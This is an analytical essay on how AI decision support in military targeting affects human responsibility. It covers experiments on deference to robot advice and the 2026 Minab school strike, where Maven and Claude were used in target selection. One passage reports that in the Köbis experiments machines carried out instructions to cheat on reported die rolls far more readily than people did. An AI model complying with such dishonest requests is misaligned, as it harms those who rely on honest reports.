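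A hospital program called APACHE is a better comparison for targeting software. It estimates when treatment has become futile, and its designers meant doctors only to consult it. Cummings feared that a doctor could come to think the computer had made the decision to turn off life support. In her account, the program's accuracy increases this danger, because overworked staff rely on it more each time it is right, until they follow its advice by default. On this account, the two claims in B.'s remark are connected, because people first trust the machine's accuracy and then feel relieved of the decision.

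Other parts of her argument have held up less well. She cited the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported virtually no cases of people refusing to fire from a distance, but drone crews whom Campo and Lee interviewed have since described questioning orders to strike and refusing shots.

Cummings also came to put more weight on human error. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she argued that people under time pressure tend not to evaluate all the relevant information, and that autonomous weapons could in theory decide faster and more accurately. This is compatible with her earlier warning, since a machine can be more accurate than the person using it and still make that person feel less responsible. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, denies that users inevitably feel less responsible. He argues that people can use such systems as extensions of their own will and keep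 both control and responsibility.

### Arkin's case for machines without anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the strongest case for machines without emotions, arguing in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a campaign group that disagrees with him, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's summary of his view that such machines "wouldn't get angry or scared" and wouldn't seek revenge. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* takes his main point to be that humans are notoriously unreliable and commit war crimes frighteningly often. On this argument, a robot needs to behave better than soldiers do, but not perfectly.

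Arkin relied partly on a 2006 army survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report doing so. The survey can't show that anger caused the mistreatment.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) accept that passion causes atrocities but argue that Arkin's side overlooks those committed without it. They cite Herbert Kitchener, who commanded the British in the Second Boer War and organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, measuring success by a weekly "bag". They also cite the SS, who sorted prisoners by coloured triangles, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War by numbers. They argue that sorting people into fixed categories and killing by procedure weakens restraint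 even in less extreme cases, but stress that they don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide. Barack Obama said in 2020 that with drones "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind everyone it wasn't target practice.

Renic and Schwarz then apply Kelman's three processes to the machine. In their view, the machine can take a superior's place in authorization because it seems neutral and more capable than the person using it. Its routines dehumanize the operator as well as the target, because the operator loses the habit of judging. They value the uncertain cases in war because a person may stop and think in them.

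Their examples don't show that a lack of emotion caused the killing. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were often distressed, Eichmann boasted of his zeal, and American troops in Vietnam were frequently angry. Each campaign had a policy that set the wrong category of target or rewarded the wrong number, and a dispassionate machine would have carried it out as these people did.

Arkin is therefore most convincing about soldiers who break their orders, and Renic and Schwarz are most convincing about soldiers who follow them. A machine without anger wouldn't have shot the villagers at My Lai out of rage, but it also wouldn't have landed a helicopter between them and the soldiers, as Hugh Thompson did. And if the order is to attack every junior militant at home, choosing the names without anger doesn't protect the militants' families.

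The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objected that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who is rational and compassionate. He added that the weapons don't decide anything, since they only apply rules people gave them. Renic and Schwarz accept that people constantly fall short of this ideal, but reply that people, unlike machines, can at least recognise when to stop. Schwarz and Renic continue the dispute in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). Both sides are writing about weapons that fire by themselves. With decision support, a person can still relent, so the question is whether the machine's advice makes him less likely to do so.

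### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated drone strikes. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight images of places for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, rated their confidence and heard a humanoid robot's opinion. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

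The robot told the participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they didn't know that it agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and went against their first answer about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answers. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent.

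Changing an answer is not irrational in itself. Suppose the participant and the robot make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, one of them must be right:

chance that the participant is right = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)]

Here *p* is how often the participant is right and *r* is how often the robot is. If *p* is 72 per cent and a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees with him, the participant has only a 22 per cent chance of being right, so he should switch. If the robot is guessing, his chance is still 72 per cent and he should ignore it. The participants' mistake was to assume the robot was good at the task without having been shown any evidence.

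This is mainly evidence that participants trusted the robot's accuracy. Those who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often. But they rated it afterwards, when people who had followed it had a reason to call it intelligent. Participants who switched their answers also became no more confident, averaging 48.9 out of 100 before and 48.4 after. They may have thought the robot was about as accurate as they were, which would have given them little reason to prefer either answer. A wish to share the blame for a mistake could then have led them to switch, but the experiment didn't test that.

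Two other results count against the idea that a machine's impersonality made killing easier to approve. Participants who had first identified a target as an enemy were more likely to change their minds than those who had first identified a civilian, so the robot's advice turned people against a strike more easily than it turned them toward one. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots slightly more than the least humanlike. If machines persuade people by seeming impersonal, participants should have trusted the least humanlike robot more. But none of these robots gave its advice as only a number on a screen, as Lavender does, and there was no human adviser for comparison.

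### Cheating through a machine

Nils Köbis and colleagues studied delegation in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants earned more if they reported a higher die roll. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Those who used a machine wrote explicit rules for it, chose its training data, or set a dial between accuracy and profit.

About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent with explicit rules and only 12 to 16 per cent with the dial. Some people may have picked a middle setting on the dial without thinking of it as a lie, which would exaggerate the last drop.

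Trust in the machine's accuracy can't explain this, because participants could read a die without a machine. The results fit relief from responsibility, and they suggest that the relief comes from not having to spell out the lie. Both the rules and the dial involved a machine, but to cheat with rules, participants had to write down the lie, whereas the dial let them ask for profit and leave the lie to the machine. When participants could give instructions in ordinary language, they didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines complied much more often than people did.

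The only harm was to the experimenters' budget, and the participants were instructing the machine instead of taking its advice, so their position differed from that of an officer who approves a recommended name. They more closely resemble an officer who lowers Lavender's cutoff because his superiors want more targets. He adds hundreds of men to the list without naming any of them, much as the participants asked for profit without stating a false number.

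### Cadets and their advisers

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, each cadet worked on intelligence and target validation in a simulated command centre with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then chose whether to sacrifice all the soldiers, all the civilians or a mixture in a fictional war. Sacrificing every soldier meant about six million deaths in total, and every civilian about four million.

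After making a first choice, each cadet read the assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer (49 per cent), as did ten of the 21 with a human assistant (48 per cent). The typical answer moved from sacrificing most of the soldiers to a balance between the two groups. The assistant then advised the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first answer.

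This doesn't show that the cadets trusted the advice to be accurate or felt relieved of responsibility. The advice gave them no new facts to trust, and they explained their choices by citing outcomes, duties, personal values and trust in their teammate. Many seem to have followed whichever consideration they had read last. The robot had no detectable advantage over the human, although with groups this small, a true difference of 25 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

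In a review in *AI and Ethics*, Oimann and Salatino (2025), of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, ask whether a commander should answer for an autonomous weapon as he does for a subordinate. In one study they cite, Japanese participants held a commander equally responsible for a war crime whether he had sent a human pilot or an autonomous system, while Germans and Americans blamed him more if he had sent the system. Even if using a machine makes an officer feel less responsible, other people don't seem to see him that way.

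In an experiment Salatino and colleagues published in 2025, cadets played drone operators who had to weigh an attack against the risk to civilians. They worked alone, with an aggressive AI or with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions changed with the AI's advice, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. This is some evidence that AI advice relieves people of a sense of responsibility. But the conservative AI had this effect too, so feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily lead people to attack more.

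*Conscientious Centaurs*, from the U.S. Marine Corps University, notes that little research has examined the moral and psychological effects of autonomous weapons on the people who will use them. None of these experiments compared the same recommendation with and without a sign of objectivity, such as a score to one decimal place or the words "statistical model". That comparison would test B.'s remark more directly.

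### A name, a reason and a first look

Designers have proposed several remedies, and researchers have tested a few of them, mostly in cockpits. The easiest to introduce is making one named person answer for each decision. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance in a simulated cockpit were significantly less prone to automation bias. Cummings reports that in an experiment the same group published in 2000, participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag, followed fewer wrong instructions and did better overall.

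Telling people they are accountable may not work as well on professionals. In a test with 25 airline pilots that the group reported in 1998, it made no difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. An officer who has signed target files for years may likewise treat one more signature as a formality.

Who will read his reasons also matters. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more critically mainly when they know before deciding that they must explain themselves, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to give the audience what it wants. If B. had needed to justify his decisions to superiors who were demanding more targets, he would probably have found rejecting a name harder than approving one. A reviewer outside the chain of command with no stake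 in the number of strikes would be a better audience.

Another proposal is to show the officer the evidence before the score, so that he forms his own view first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. They tried several obstacles, including making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Taken together, the obstacles reduced how often people followed bad advice, but participants liked these designs less.

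But Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard the robot, and most of them still deferred to it. Looking at the file first doesn't protect a judgement that the officer holds weakly, but it does leave a record of what he thought before the machine influenced him. A reviewer could then find the files where he changed his mind and ask why.

The evidence must also be easy to read. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner because they thought it was descending towards them. It was climbing, but the display didn't show how fast its altitude was changing, so the crew had to work that out in their heads or on paper. Operators also need time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto its targeting solution, which was too little time to think of a reason, let alone write one down.

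Cummings suggests having as few people as possible share a decision, so that each feels more responsible. This conflicts with the usual advice to have several people check a target, unless the checkers work independently and one person is answerable for the result.

Devitt (2022) warns against placing too much responsibility on that person. An officer whom the system steers towards approval may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for faults that others built in. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the interviews researchers use to reconstruct difficult decisions, and assessing AI as a workplace risk, as employers do with dangerous machinery. These methods would help an army find out whether its staff feel detached from their decisions or blame themselves for things they couldn't control.

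The people who set the cutoff should therefore also have to sign off by name. Köbis found that people cheated less when they had to state exactly what they wanted, which suggests going further. Before an officer lowers a cutoff, the software could show him the files of ten randomly chosen men this would add and require him to approve or reject each one. If he rejects four, he knows he would probably reject many of the hundreds he was about to add, and he can't easily say that the machine chose them.

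## 2026: the Iran war and the Minab school strike

An officer who reads every file carefully can still approve a strike on civilians if the file is wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The American military's target database still listed the building as a naval facility.

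According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 teachers (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026), while a Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 children were killed (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026).

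### Maven in the first days of the war

American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, on a far larger scale in Iran than in Somalia. At a Palantir conference on 12 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its role. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into a "common operating picture". It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

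A commander still decided whether to strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" may overstate Claude's role. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

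The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Americans had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and that Israel was also using Maven. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, proposed the bomb or only showed the building on a map, so the figure can't be read as the number of strikes a machine recommended.

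The United States and Israel chose when to attack, and buildings don't move, so staff could have checked the fixed targets in the weeks before. They would have been limited to an average of 86 seconds per target only if they had approved 1,000 targets one after another in a single day.

### How the school stayed on the list

In 2013 the school shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab describes satellite images from 2016 that show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school.

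An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and in 2020 Congress's auditors warned of long-standing deficiencies.

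The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for both databases, had little reason to look at Minab. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had never been one of the agency's priorities, unlike Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Hürriyet Daily News cites a person familiar with the preliminary inquiry as saying that Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, then used the agency's old data for the strike's coordinates.

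The imagery was reportedly seven years old, while the 2009 instruction on estimating civilian harm required analysts to search for schools in images no more than 90 days old. But the images' age can't be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 would already have shown the fence. Someone who studied them could have seen that the building was no longer part of the base, although the fence and gate wouldn't have shown what it was used for.

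The armed forces keep a second list, the no-strike list, of places such as schools and hospitals that they must not attack, and checking it might have prevented the mistake. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on it stopped after the Pentagon under Hegseth made deep cuts to the office responsible. "They have no budget," he said. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that only one person there was working on civilian protection, but wouldn't say how many were. Hürriyet Daily News also quotes a former official, possibly the same one, who saw the strike as a natural result of the cuts.

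Bloomberg's investigation also names staffing cuts among the causes, which makes the claim more credible than if it came only from former staff, who may be quick to blame their successors' cuts. The cuts can't explain the original error, because the database had been wrong for years before Hegseth took over in 2025. But with more staff, someone might have found the error in time.

Vetting, which is optional, was another chance to find it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but it isn't clear whether Central Command asked for it.

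The last chance to catch outdated intelligence came shortly before the attack. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab, the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

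### Would people have made the same mistake without AI?

| Check | What went wrong | Would it have failed without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database | Yes |
| The target database | Nobody corrected the entry | Yes, since people update much of it by hand |
| The no-strike list | Staff reportedly stopped updating it | Probably |
| Vetting | It was optional, and perhaps nobody asked for it | Possibly, but a shorter target list would have left more time |
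| Warnings about old data | Commanders went ahead anyway | Possibly, since the hurry was theirs |
| Review before approval | Staff reportedly relied too much on Maven | Less likely, if an analyst had opened a recent image |

The upper half of the table describes an old problem. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. No AI system had recommended the target. The CIA had meant to destroy a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases that should have prevented the strike still listed the embassy at its former address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the attack went ahead.

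Software could have made mistaken strikes more frequent by increasing the number of targets. Suppose one entry in every 1,000 in a target database describes a military site that has since become civilian. An air force that attacks 100 targets a day will hit such a place about once every ten days, while one using the same database to attack 1,000 will hit one about every day. The slower air force also has more time to discover its first mistake and check the remaining entries before making a second.

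A common operating picture could also make old information look new. If a radar track from ten seconds ago and a building record from ten years ago appear in the same style on the same map, an officer may assume that both are current. A yellowing photograph in a paper file would look old. Designers can solve this by displaying the age of every item. Some software was already tracking that age, as the warnings that commanders bypassed show.

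According to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, an article on the French site Developpez.com that also summarises Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven had contributed to the strike. Excessive use could mean that staff accepted what Maven displayed without checking further, as participants in experiments followed a robot that was guessing. It could also mean that staff used Maven to produce more targets than anyone could check. Training officers to doubt the display might help with the first problem, but it would do little about the second unless commanders also accepted fewer targets.

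Erfan writes that staff relied on Maven for work that used to take human analysts hours. An analyst who spent those hours might have noticed a playground in a recent image and saved the school. But the analyst might equally have missed the error, because people had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. If Maven logs what its users do, the investigators could find out whether anyone opened a recent image of the school, and how often staff opened recent images of the other targets that day.

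### Each could think another had checked

B., the Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval, described something close to displacement of responsibility, with a machine as the authority. The published accounts of Minab point more towards diffusion. The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 could expect the people who maintained the database to see it, and those people could expect analysts to report changes. Central Command's staff could rely on the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the commander could rely on all of them. None of these people had to believe that a machine or any particular person had chosen the school.

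The cuts to civilian-protection staff could have made this worse. An office that loses most of its people still appears on the organisation chart, so a planner who hasn't heard about the cuts may go on relying on a check that nobody is doing.

Diffusion of responsibility also extended to private companies. Palantir built the platform, Anthropic made a model used in it, and government agencies supplied the data. A Palantir engineer could assume that the agencies were responsible for their own data, while an officer could assume that a system with so many sources would identify a school. Both assumptions are reasonable, but if both people make them, nobody checks the date of the entry.

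Anthropic's rules might not have helped prevent the Minab strike. Airwars reports that the company, in a dispute with the Pentagon, had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its AI for surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. Maven only recommends targets, so a company could strictly enforce the rule against fully autonomous weapons and still have its model in the targeting process that led to the strike.

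All this shows that many people divided the work, but not how responsible any of them felt. They didn't know that they were about to kill schoolchildren, so the moral standard at stake was the more modest one of finding out what a building is before bombing it. An officer who sincerely thought the intelligence agency had checked was mistaken, but didn't knowingly break that standard. An officer who suspected that nobody had checked, and felt untroubled because so many others were involved, had morally disengaged from his duty to check.

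The warnings make it harder to believe the innocent explanation in the case of the senior commanders. Someone who has read that his intelligence is badly out of date can't easily assume that someone else has updated it. Diffusion of responsibility may still have made it easier to go ahead, since many people had handled the list. But "expediency" sounds more like moral justification, if the commanders thought that speed would protect their forces or shorten the war. That argument is strong for a mobile missile launcher, which may fire or drive away within the hour, but much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

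### From denial to an unreleased report

In early March, President Trump claimed that Iran had struck the school. The Intercept (2026) reported that three current and former defence officials disputed the claim and that Hegseth declined to support it. The claim was hard to defend because the missiles were Tomahawks, which Iran doesn't have.

On 11 March several newspapers reported the military's preliminary finding. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two American officials who said the United States had carried out the attack. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human error, after critics had been quick to suspect AI. That month the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gave it long-term status.

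An officer from outside Central Command led the full investigation and submitted a report in April, but Central Command was still holding it in July. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost at once that the site of the school had been hit. Yet more than 120 days after the strike, it reported, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

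When Fox News asked Trump whether he would release them, he said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested, without giving evidence, that images of missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated".

Bandura calls denying or disputing harm "distortion of consequences". At Minab, this can only have come after the deaths, so it doesn't explain why anyone approved the strike. The president may not even have been morally disengaging. If he knew the missile was American, he was deceiving the public but not necessarily himself. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours, but that doesn't establish what he had heard when he blamed Iran.

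The handling of the evidence may matter more than the president's words, because American officers were still approving strikes. After an attack, analysts assess the damage in three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July, which his sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. They also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned in interviews. An officer choosing targets in April therefore couldn't use those interviews to avoid repeating the mistake.

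One American official offered a more innocent explanation, telling CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years. A CNN source said both reviews could have taken place at the same time. The agency's staff also had a reason not to volunteer. The year before, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director lost his job after it reached the press.

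Bloomberg published its account of the unreleased inquiry in September. In October, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Palantir's chief technology officer said replacing Claude had not disrupted operations. If so, Claude probably wasn't essential to the targeting, although Palantir has an interest in presenting its suppliers as replaceable. The change could make it harder to reconstruct what Maven recommended on 28 February, unless the Pentagon has kept the earlier version.

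Palantir's recent emphasis on protecting civilians also has a political side. TIME wrote in November that this emphasis anticipates the company's challenge in a divided Washington.

### Two ways to excuse someone

The headlines of these stories are more definite than the findings. Developpez.com's headline attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, and Erfan's says the Pentagon blamed AI, but both articles list AI as one of several causes. Someone who reads only the headline would think a machine killed the children, which is convenient for the commanders who bypassed the warnings and the officials who cut the staff.

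"A human decided" is true, because a commander approved the strike, but it can also be an excuse for the companies that sold the software and for anyone who demanded more targets than people could check. "Human error" doesn't identify anyone either. Several thousand people may have worked on the campaign, and if the error is attributed to humans in general, each of them can feel that someone else was responsible.

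*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) at least names a responsible institution. It compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The United States called the first, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, a "tragic incident", and the second, a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, a "tragic mistake". "Incident" leaves out the person who acted, as "target serviced" does in a strike report. "Mistake" implies that somebody acted, but "tragic" suggests bad luck, and those responsible for the Minab strike had at least one warning that something could go wrong.

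A useful account would name the decisions and who made them. Someone left two databases unconnected, someone cut the office that maintained the no-strike list, and someone chose to go ahead despite the warnings. Saying that Maven increased the number of targets doesn't excuse any of these people, since using it that way was also a decision, made by others.

### What could prevent another Minab

Some targeting experts want more automation. The Decoder describes their proposals to connect the military's databases and automatically check each target against public services such as Google Maps, so that a person can examine anything odd. The Pentagon has since announced a programme of AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. There is a strong case for connecting the databases, because the 2019 note would then have been attached to the building's record.

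Some warnings are more useful than others, so it is not enough to object that the software warned the commanders and they ignored it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 entries are more than five years old. A warning about age will appear on 600 files, and officers in a hurry will learn to click past it. If a public map marks five of the thousand as schools or clinics, staff can examine all five in a morning. But the map may omit a small school, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a match should send the file to a person rather than remove the target automatically.

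Automation would also not fix the shortage of people trained in targeting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field, which had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. An alert for human review achieves little if no trained person is free to do the review. There is also no evidence so far that the software protects civilians by itself, as Shabibi found in Somalia.

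Another remedy would be to make vetting compulsory. The Joint Chiefs' worry about overloading the agencies is a good objection for targets that appear without warning, but a weak one for buildings on a list prepared before a war. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a building with a recent image and a public map, 50 analysts could check 1,000 buildings in one ten-hour day. If there aren't enough analysts, the commander could begin the war with fewer targets.

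The software could also block the release of a file with old data until an officer enters their name and a reason for going ahead. That officer could then no longer assume that someone else had dealt with the warning. But officers might routinely enter a stock reason such as "expediency" unless an outside reviewer could send files back.

Hudson proposes that grave harm to civilians should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. After Minab, such a rule could have forced the military to look for other wrong entries during the war. A commander would object that a general pause exposes his troops, and that an enemy could exaggerate civilian deaths, or cause them, to stop the attacks.

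A narrower pause would meet most of this objection. Commanders could keep defending their forces and attacking targets that someone was watching, but suspend strikes on buildings known only from the same database until analysts had checked them against recent images. The military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school, so it could have begun those checks that week.
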